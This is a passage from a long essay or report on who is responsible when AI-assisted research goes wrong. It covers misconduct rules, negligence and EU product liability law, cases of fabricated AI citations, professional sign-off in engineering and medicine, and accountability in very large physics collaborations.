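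Setting rules in advance also requires people to agree on them. The computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed disagreed widely about which uses of AI needed disclosure. A detailed rule about today's agents could soon be out of date, and a duty to check results against the original data would probably last longer than a list of permitted tools.

The penalties would have to be lighter than those for misconduct, since the rules would also apply to people who neither caused nor intended harm. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), James Miller, the economist who criticised arXiv's ban, says that listing an invented reference is like driving 3 mph over the limit and deserves "a speeding ticket". He was arguing for leniency, but the comparison also suits Spector-Bagdady's proposal, because the police can issue a speeding ticket without proving that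 the driver hit anyone or meant to speed.

Universities could adopt checking and record-keeping rules now, without waiting for HHS to act, and enforce them as conditions of employment. Part 93 leaves them free to deal with conduct outside its definition of misconduct. A breach of these rules would count towards a federal finding only if it were also a significant departure from accepted practice, and the university would still have to prove the other elements.

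## Who is legally liable for a wrong claim

A finding of misconduct can end a scientist's career, but it does not pay for anyone's medical treatment. Suppose a hospital raised its standard dose because of the drug study, and a patient on the higher dose suffered kidney damage. The patient could seek compensation from the four authors, their university, the journal, the company that developed the AI research agent, or the clinician who prescribed the drug.

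She would usually have to sue for negligence. The details differ between countries, but she must generally prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused her injury.

It should be fairly easy to prove that the submitting author was careless. Negligence does not require that she knew of a particular risk, so her conduct can be negligent even if it was not reckless under the misconduct rules. Causation is harder to prove. Suppose 2% of patients on the old dose suffer this kind of kidney damage, compared with 3% on the new one. Of every 30 people injured on the new dose, 20 would have been injured anyway, so the chance that the higher dose caused this patient's injury is only one in three. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject the patient's claim unless she had other evidence. If the rate on the new dose were 5%,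 the chance would be 60%, and she could prove causation.

### The authors and their university

A legal claim over a careless statement is called negligent misstatement, and it depends on whether the person who made the statement owed a duty to the person harmed. English courts have recognised such a duty since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The judges held that someone with special skill who takes responsibility for information can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. The bank still won because it had expressly declined responsibility.

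Researchers who publish a journal article do not usually know who will rely on it or for what. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), English judges held that auditors owed no duty to an investor who had used a company's published accounts when deciding to buy its shares. The researchers who wrote the drug study would make a similar argument. Courts find a duty more readily for bodily injury than for financial loss, and American law can make someone who carelessly gives false information liable to a third person whom it endangers. Even so, the patient would have to persuade a court to apply that principle to published research. Her claim would be stronger if one of the researchers had personally advised the hospital on its doses.

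If the authors are liable for careless work, their employer usually is too, even if it did nothing wrong. This helps a patient when the authors cannot afford to pay, but she would still have to show that they owed her a duty. She could also sue the university for its own carelessness, for example in giving researchers an agent without teaching them to check its work. She would then have to show that the university owed her a duty, and some public universities in the United States are immune from such claims.

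American universities face a bigger financial risk from the government. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement that matters to a federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth count as knowledge, but ordinary carelessness does not. In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to obtain and keep federal grants.

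The drug team could face such a claim if it used the regression in a grant application after deliberately avoiding a check that would have exposed the error. Any money recovered would go to the government and any whistleblower who brought the case, not to the patient.

### The journal

American courts have protected publishers even when readers were seriously injured. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The plaintiffs had needed liver transplants after using the book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat.

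They argued that the book was a defective product, which would have made the publisher liable without proof of carelessness. The court said that the physical book may be a product but the ideas in it are not. It reasoned that manufacturers can bear the cost of accidents their goods cause, but that a similar rule for words could seriously discourage people from sharing ideas.

The court rejected the negligence claim because, in its view, a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. Nor did the publisher have to warn readers that the book might be incomplete, since it could not know what to warn them about without checking the contents. The opinion cites several similar decisions, including *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), in which a nursing student injured herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook and lost her claim against the publisher. She had also accused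 an author of negligence. *Winter* did not decide what authors owe their readers, but it relied partly on the constitutional protection of speech, which authors could invoke too. The court noted that a claim of fraudulent or intentional misrepresentation might be stronger, so authors who knowingly invented data would be in a worse legal position than those who checked their work carelessly.

A journal chooses reviewers and can demand changes, so it does more than the publisher in *Winter*, which had neither written nor edited the mushroom book. The patient could therefore argue that the journal had taken on a duty to check. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a publisher can take on such a duty, and it contrasted *Winter* with a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of guarantee. Peer review probably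 isn't such a guarantee, because reviewers often cannot see the data and journals don't normally promise that a result is right. A journal would run a greater risk if it advertised that it had verified every analysis, which unfortunately gives publishers a reason to promise little.

### The clinician

The patient's best claim is probably against the people who treated her. A clinician clearly owes his own patient a duty of care, so the dispute would be over whether he acted reasonably. If the drug's label and established guidelines recommended the old dose, abandoning that dose because of a single study may have been careless. The patient could make the same complaint about the hospital that changed its standard dose.

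But a clinician who followed the hospital's instructions and had no reason to doubt a peer-reviewed paper would have a good defence. Malpractice law and professional licensing hold him responsible for his decision, but they do not require him to rerun a published regression. So the only people who were careless may well be people who owed the patient no duty, in which case she would have to bear the loss herself.

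### The AI developer

In their terms of use, developers commonly tell users to check the output, disclaim any promise that it is accurate, and limit their own liability. Some also require business users to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues. If the four authors had to pay compensation, they would therefore struggle to recover the money from the developer. The terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them, but the developer could still cite them as evidence that it had reasonably left the checking to scientists.

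She could try to avoid the question of carelessness by arguing that the agent was a defective product. *Winter* gives this argument limited support. The Ninth Circuit compared aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. An agent that runs a regression on the wrong column seems to fit this description, but one that drafts a paragraph of medical advice is more like the mushroom book. The remark about software was only an aside, and it long predates AI research agents.

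### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, partly settles this question by treating software as a product. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems and software supplied through the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may bring it under the new ones.

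Under the directive, the patient would not have to show that the developer was careless. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused her injury. Several provisions would help her:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect.
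- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.
- The developer cannot use its terms of use to limit what it owes her, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.
- The developer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that the authors should have caught the error.

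According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so nobody could bring a claim under the directive on the ground that the paper itself was defective. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). Courthouse News reports that an Austrian newspaper columnist had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours. A reader who followed the advice was injured, and the court held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

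The agent, unlike the paper, is a product, unless it is free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. But its error reached the patient through a paper, a hospital and a clinician. The developer would argue that the agent only supplied information, and that nobody is entitled to expect a research tool to set doses safely without review. The patient would reply that the agent failed at the analysis it was supposed to perform. Courts have not yet applied the directive to such a case, but the developer seems to have the better argument. The patient would have a much stronger claim if the hospital had used software that calculated her dose from the published result. The manufacturer of that software could be liable even though the authors made the original mistake.

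The directive also covers only some kinds of loss.

| Loss caused by the drug study | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's medical costs and lost income | Yes, if a defective product caused her injury |
| The patient's pain and suffering | Yes, as far as national law allows |
| The hospital's spending on a dose that did not work | No; the loss is purely financial, and only natural persons can claim |
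| A private investor's loss on the drug company's shares | No; the loss is purely financial |
| Another laboratory's corrupted research data | No; the data are for professional use |

National law may still allow people to recover these losses on other grounds, such as breach of contract.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under specific conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025, the Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal withdrawal that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A patient who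 accuses a European university of using AI carelessly must therefore rely on national rules of evidence.

Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed this for software and AI systems in October 2026. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

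### An expert witness loses his credibility

Fabricated references have had quicker consequences outside journals. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case in Minnesota's federal district court, the state's attorney general defended a law against deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of people) in election campaigns. He submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation, who had drafted it with help from GPT-4o. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

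The opposing side challenged the declaration. Hancock admitted the errors, explained how they had happened and stood by his substantive points. The attorney general asked to file a corrected version. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to allow a corrected one. She did not believe that Hancock had cited fake sources intentionally, and she accepted that his points might be accurate. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the fake citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. She was particularly troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for the declaration.

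The order did not fine Hancock, and the attorney general did not lose the case because of it. The judge accepted another expert's declaration and declined to block the law. An appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the government published Deloitte's report, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, alerted the media to its errors. Fortune (2025) reports that the errors included references to nonexistent research and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

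Correspondence in the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* shows that the department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors in its report. It corrected the report but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

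The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, because that payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards. It also cited Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid the money.

### What a contract and an oath add

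Deloitte and Hancock had each made a formal commitment to a particular recipient, who could act as soon as the errors came to light. The department had paid for work of an agreed standard and could ask for its money back. The judge needed evidence she could trust and had the power to disregard a declaration she found unreliable. Neither had to show that a false reference had injured anyone, or even that the conclusions were wrong.

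Most readers of a journal article have no contractual promise to enforce. Authors often promise the publisher by contract that their work is original, but a false reference rarely costs the publisher enough to justify a lawsuit. Readers also have less reason to look for mistakes than an opponent in court does. A contract alone does not solve this problem, since an outside academic, not the department, exposed the errors in Deloitte's report.

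If the hospital had commissioned the drug study, it could have withheld the last payment until someone had checked the regression, which might have prevented the patient's injury. If the authors had broken the contract and the hospital had used the result anyway, the hospital could have sued them for breach, but the patient usually could not have, because she was not a party to the contract.

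## Professional sign-off in medicine and engineering

In engineering and medicine, the law determines who may sign for work, what they must do first and what they can lose afterwards. An engineer who approves the drawings for a bridge makes a promise to the public, most of whom have no contract with her. Signers in both professions have long taken responsibility for work they often did not do themselves, a problem that AI now creates for scientific authors.

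### The engineer's seal

Every US state licenses engineers, and states generally require a licensed engineer's personal seal on plans for structures that could endanger the public. Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes an engineer personally responsible for the contents of every document she seals, whether she prepared it or someone else did under her immediate supervision.

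An engineer may seal only work of which she was in "responsible charge". *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code defines this as independent control and direction of the work, using her own initiative, skill and judgement. The phrase does not refer to financial liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, is stricter. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and either to make the engineering decisions or to direct the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. Schuklenk's guarantor, who reviews and approves a manuscript that AI wrote, would not meet this standard.

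### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The case that followed, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), documents in detail how an engineer's professional seal can fail as a safeguard.

In the original design, the second- and fourth-floor walkways hung from the atrium roof on the same long steel rods. Each walkway had its own connections to the rods, so the fourth-floor connections carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel company found this design hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there down to the second. The fourth-floor connections now carried both walkways, which doubled their load. The original design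 gave them 60% of the capacity that the building code required, and the change left them with 31%.

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without doing the necessary calculations and assured an architect that it was safe. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had sealed a key structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. When the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium. Duncan and Gillum checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

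The state board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations. Gillum argued that he could not accept responsibility for the later drawings because the steel company had prepared them and he had no authority over its employees. A scientist might make a similar argument about an AI agent. The judges answered that his seal made him responsible for the whole project unless he attached a statement naming the documents he did not take responsibility for, which he had not done. They also rejected the excuse that engineers customarily left such connections to steel companies. The duty was non-delegable, meaning that the engineer remained responsible even if someone else did the work.

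The finding of gross negligence rested on "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". This sounds like recklessness under the US misconduct rule, but it is easier to prove, because a misconduct committee must show that an author knew of a particular risk. The judges thought the danger of neglecting a structural engineer's duty was obvious from the nature of the job, and they inferred indifference from what the two men had failed to do. Under a similar standard, the drug study's submitting author would be in serious trouble, because she knew that nobody had checked the regression and that checking it was her job.

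The judges also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen. But the board filed its complaint only after the collapse. The third-floor walkway also fell short of the code, yet it was still standing. Without the collapse, probably nobody would have reopened the drawings, and a wrong regression rarely causes such a visible failure.

### Sealing a design that AI helped to make

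NSPE's ethics board has applied these ideas to AI in a hypothetical case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A's mentor, who used to review the engineer's reports, has retired. Engineer A uses AI software to draft both a report on groundwater contamination at a site and plans for changing the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

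The ethics board found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without keeping responsible charge, though it did not object to using AI for them. It found the checking of the report adequate, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It advised engineers to treat AI like an intern by setting limits on the solution in advance, questioning its output and accepting only what they understand.

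The board quotes NSPE's rule that reviewing finished work is not responsible charge, yet it accepts a review of a finished draft for the report. Perhaps it saw the report as mostly a write-up of what Engineer A had learned from observing the site for more than a year, whereas the plans contained design decisions that no person had made. That distinction would make sense for scientific papers too, because an author who lets an agent phrase her findings gives up much less control than one who lets it choose the variables.

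The board first argues that AI's contribution to the documents warranted disclosure, then concludes that engineers have no obligation to disclose AI use unless a contract requires it. Journals, by contrast, have detailed rules on disclosure but few on how closely an author must direct the work.

State licensing boards, unlike NSPE, can take a licence away. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as one more software tool and tells engineers to review whatever they seal. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is much stricter in its 2025 guidelines on AI. Under these guidelines, engineers must be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program, should not use AI for work outside their existing competence, and must keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

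The requirement to reproduce the output would have helped in the drug study, because anyone redoing the regression from the data file would have had to choose a column. The requirement may be hard to apply to more complex work. Engineers already depend on structural software whose calculations they could not realistically do by hand, and North Carolina presumably does not expect them to. A board may be able to ask for no more than a check with a second, independent program.

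These rules are new, and there is little sign yet of how boards will enforce them. In *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the newsletter of the national council of licensing boards (NCEES), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under professional oversight, rather than whether an engineer used it at all. She would have firms use AI for scheduling and correspondence before they use it on anything that an engineer seals. The ACEC Research Institute, an industry body, also accepts in *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) that the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions however a firm uses AI.

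### Radiologists who disagree with AI

A radiologist who signs a report on a brain scan is responsible for the reading, whether or not software also examined the image. If the patient later sues, the jury may learn what the software found. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 adults living in the United States took part.

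Each participant acted as a juror in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share was about 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, which was not clearly different, and about 73% when AI had found it, although the radiologist had made the same mistake each time. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something AI correctly finds could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

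Some participants also learned how often the software was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly as a result. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from about 73% to 49%. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer.

Jurors have good reason to want this information. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 45 of them but also flags 95 healthy scans. About two thirds of its 140 alarms are then false, so a radiologist has to reject most of them to do her job well. A juror who hears only about the one she wrongly rejected might conclude that she ignored an obvious warning. If radiologists expect this, they may start to accept alarms that they think are false. Their sign-off would then be a weaker check on the software,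 and patients would have more unnecessary tests.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a second experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case. In both, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed, causing irreversible brain damage. In one version she read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other she read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, sampling error alone would allow a true difference of anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

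Mock jurors seem to have rewarded evidence that the radiologist had formed her own view, which is also one of the better-supported ways to reduce automation bias. But they were rewarding a procedure, and a radiologist could get the same legal protection by only glancing at each scan before opening the AI's result. A careful first reading also uses up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. Participants in both experiments responded to short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate with one another, which might reduce or increase these differences.

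### A diagnosis that no doctor signs

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and reports whether the patient should see a specialist. No doctor interprets the images. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in 2018. Its manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for its output when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance as a doctor would.

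This arrangement is possible because the system answers one question about one kind of patient. In the trial that led to its authorisation, it detected about 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. The manufacturer and its insurer can use figures like these to estimate how many cases it will miss and what those misses will cost. A general research agent might run a regression on drug data and then draft a history of taxation. Its developer would find such estimates much harder to make, so developers tend to leave the risk with the user.

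### Releasing a batch of medicine

In some ways, the EU's Qualified Person resembles a scientific author more closely than an engineer does. Before a batch of medicine can be sold in the EU, a Qualified Person must certify that the manufacturer made and tested it in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person usually has a degree in pharmacy or a related science and practical experience in testing medicines. National authorities can suspend Qualified Persons who neglect their duties.

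The Qualified Person did not make the tablets and may not have run any tests. She would not be considered to have been in responsible charge in NSPE's sense. When she signs, she relies on a documented system in which trained staff record each step, the company investigates any departure from the approved process, and government inspectors audit the factory. A laboratory that ran an agent with complete logs and fixed checks would give its authors something similar to rely on, but hardly any research groups work like that.

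The EU is deciding which AI models drug manufacturers may use. On 7 July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to its manufacturing rules. European inspectors drafted it with an international network of their counterparts, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. PharmTech (2026) explains that the draft covers only models that do not change during use and always produce the same output from the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, broadly those that affect patient safety or product quality. They may use these models for other tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

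A consistent model can still make the same mistake every time, but a company can test it before relying on it and expect the results to hold. That is much harder with a system that may answer the same question differently tomorrow. The industry body ISPE objected that the restriction would hold back innovation, and proposed allowing other models in critical tasks if companies evaluated them rigorously and kept them under control. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) notice *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* acknowledges that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The agency heard from experts on 30 June 2026 and is still considering the question. The text was still a draft in October 2026, and according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), the agency expects to publish the annex in early 2027.

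If the draft's wording survives, a drug company could not let a language model decide whether a tablet contains the right dose. Under most journals' rules, researchers studying the drug could still use a language model to work out the right dose and publish the answer. EMA is preparing separate guidance on AI in clinical development, but it is for companies seeking approval for their medicines, not for journals.

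### How scientific authorship compares

| What supports the signature | Engineer | Qualified Person | Scientific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to lose | State licence | Authorities can suspend her | None |
| Control over the work | Directs the design | Sees the full record and can block release | Ranges from doing everything to skimming a draft |
| A bounded object | Named drawings, checked against a building code | One batch, checked against an approved specification | Often a new claim with no specification |
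| A duty to refuse | May not seal work she did not direct | May not certify a batch that fails | May withdraw, but rarely suffers for signing |
| Insurance | Usually through her firm | Usually through her employer | Rarely covers published claims |

The most obvious difference is that a scientist needs no licence to publish, so there is none to revoke. A journal can ban her, an employer can dismiss her and a funder can exclude her, but each acts separately, and she can often continue somewhere else. Still, the licence is probably not the most important item in the table, since Gillum sealed the drawing even though he had a licence to lose.

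Having a clearly bounded object to check probably does more to improve checking. A competent engineer could have compared the Hyatt connections with the building code and found that they fell well short. Most scientific claims have no equivalent standard, because publishable claims are usually new. A trial's registered analysis plan comes closest. If the drug study had had a plan that named the outcome column, a co-author with no statistical training could have compared the plan with the analysis code.

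Scientists also have less reason than engineers to refuse to sign work they haven't checked. NSPE considers "plan-stamping", sealing drawings one had no part in, to be unethical, and ICMJE's authorship criteria rule out the equivalent in science. But a researcher who skims a paper and signs it usually gets the credit with no penalty, while one who takes her name off loses a publication. Engineers face the same temptation because clients pay for the seal, but an engineering board can discipline an engineer for how she came to sign. A journal that learns an author only skimmed a paper will normally act only if the paper contains an error.

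Insurers also have an interest in engineers and doctors working carefully. An insurer can ask how a firm checks AI-assisted designs and charge more if it finds the checks inadequate. A university's insurer could do the same for research, but published errors seldom cost it anything, as the patient's difficulty in suing the researchers over the drug study suggests.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that in arrangements like these, when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked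 the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that altitude, lost control of the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

The radiologist in the mock-jury experiments may be in this position. Her hospital chose the software and perhaps decides how many scans she reads in an hour, but the patient's lawyer will ask her why she overruled the software. A junior researcher whose supervisor wants a paper a month from the laboratory's new AI agent is no better off.

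Gillum made a version of Elish's argument, and the judges had a good but limited reply. He could have reviewed the steel company's drawings, rejected them or disclaimed them in writing, and he had accepted a fee for being responsible. Someone who had the power to stop a mistake and chose not to use it is not a crumple zone. The reply depends on that power being real, so it applies much more to a professor who can delay a submission than to a student who would lose her place by doing so. The Hong Kong fertility paper is encouraging in this respect because the professor lost his posts, in addition to the student facing discipline.

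Another reply is to have the people who build the systems take on some of the responsibility, as the manufacturer of LumineticsCore has done voluntarily. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people who design or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would be hard to apply to a general language model, whose designers cannot know whether a user will ask it for something that affects public safety, such as a bridge design.

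### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Ben Green's objection would apply even if everyone shared the blame fairly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for instance to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. They often follow bad advice and override good advice. He argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody should use and lets the officials who chose them blame the people overseeing them.

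Defenders of human oversight can answer that it sometimes works. Readers who judge first and consult the AI afterwards rely on it less, and scientists usually have longer to check a result than a judge has to read a risk score. Defenders can also say that a paper's readers are free to doubt it, whereas a defendant cannot ignore the algorithm a court uses. These points limit Green's argument without refuting it, because he claims only that an agency should have to show that oversight works before relying on it, and should then submit the tool to public approval.

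The draft of Annex 22 partly follows this reasoning, since it keeps language models out of critical tasks instead of adding another signature. Journals, by contrast, accept an analysis from almost any agent as long as a person takes responsibility for it, and they ask for no evidence that a person in that position would notice a mistake. To meet Green's demand, a journal that publishes drug trials would have to plant errors in agent-written analyses, give the analyses to typical authors and count how many of the errors they caught.

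## Shared responsibility in very large research teams

An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge could check them all herself, given enough time. Some scientific papers are too large and specialised for any one author to check, yet scientists have relied on such papers for decades. These papers look like a precedent for papers that AI agents helped produce, because in both cases people take responsibility for work they could not have checked alone.

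### Five thousand authors

Hyperauthorship is authorship by hundreds or thousands of people, none of whom can vouch for the whole paper alone. The term comes from Cronin's *Hyperauthorship* (2001). Davenport and Cronin (2001) warn in a companion article, *Who dunnit?*, that a long list of names often hides what each person contributed.

The best-known example comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where the ATLAS and CMS teams each run a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. In May 2015 they combined their data to measure the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered three years earlier. Nine of the paper's 33 pages described the work, and the rest listed its 5,154 contributors, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). The teams name everyone because they see no fair way to divide the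 credit. Someone who spent ten years building part of a detector has a good claim to share the credit for whatever it finds, even if she never saw the final analysis.

Habgood-Coote notes in *What's the Point of Authors?* that many of the 5,154 listed authors had not read the paper, and that a significant number had died before it came out. The list also doesn't show who did what. *Collaborative networks* (2017), which examines the teams' two discovery papers of 2012 (2,932 and 2,898 authors), observes that large organisations divide their work in great detail but that the author lists don't show how.

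### How a collaboration approves a result

Inside the collaboration, responsibility is much less vague than the author list suggests. ATLAS and CMS use different names for the stages, but a result usually passes through something like the following:

1. A small team does the analysis within a working group that specialises in that kind of physics, and documents it in an internal note. The team often fixes its method before looking at the most important data, so that it cannot adjust the method to get the answer it wants.
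2. A few reviewers from elsewhere in the collaboration question the team and ask for further checks. They can hold the result back.
3. The draft goes to the whole collaboration. Any member can comment, and the team has to reply.
4. The leadership signs off on the paper, and the collaboration submits it to a journal, whose referees then review it as well. Members who disagree with the paper can take their names off it.

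In a very large research team, nobody checks everything, but some members have the job of questioning the analysis. Nobody had that job in the drug study. If a group of 5,000 didn't assign it, its members could just as easily assume that somebody else was checking.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 physicists, ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The detector timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, on their way from CERN, 730 kilometres away. In September 2011, OPERA reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake and now asked others to help find one. Some members thought the announcement premature and declined to sign the preprint.

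In November, OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result. The new test ruled out one kind of error, but it relied on the same timing system. The following February, the collaboration disclosed two faults in that system. A badly connected fibre-optic cable had made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early, and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate had made them seem about 15 nanoseconds late. Together, these faults account for 58 of the 60 nanoseconds. In March, the team running ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, found that neutrinos travelled no faster than light. OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned that month after a divisive vote of no confidence.

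Internal review had failed, which is not very surprising, because reading an analysis cannot reveal a loose cable. Correction worked better, because OPERA's members knew the timing system well enough to trace the fault, and they published it. But the result was so startling that physicists everywhere were looking for an error, and a loose cable behind a routine measurement might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The two leaders gave up their posts, although nobody had found misconduct.

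### Relying on colleagues' word

Hardwig, whose example of a 99-author physics paper appeared earlier, thinks that researchers in such teams have no reasonable alternative to relying on one another. A physicist who refuses to take her colleagues' word will have worse grounds for her beliefs, because the team's combined evidence supports a conclusion better than the evidence she could gather alone. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig adds that the physicist's reliance is only as good as her colleagues' characters. They have to be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their competence.

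This leaves open who knows the mass of the Higgs boson. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the team knows it. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, separates producing knowledge from possessing it. On her account, thousands of people may have to produce a result together, but an individual expert can still know it.

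That seems right about knowledge, but answerability requires more. If someone asks a physicist why the calibration is reliable, and she knows the result from her colleagues, she has to refer the question to one of them. That is a good response, provided the question eventually reaches someone who can answer it.

### Papers that nobody can answer for

Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg argue that sometimes no one can answer for all of a project's results. Their chapter *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* contrasts two kinds of large project, which Habgood-Coote describes. In France in the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony had mathematical tables calculated by a large staff, including unemployed hairdressers who, he claimed, could only add and subtract. Prony and perhaps a few mathematicians controlled the method, so they could defend and correct the tables. The three philosophers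 therefore think the tables had, in effect, a single author.

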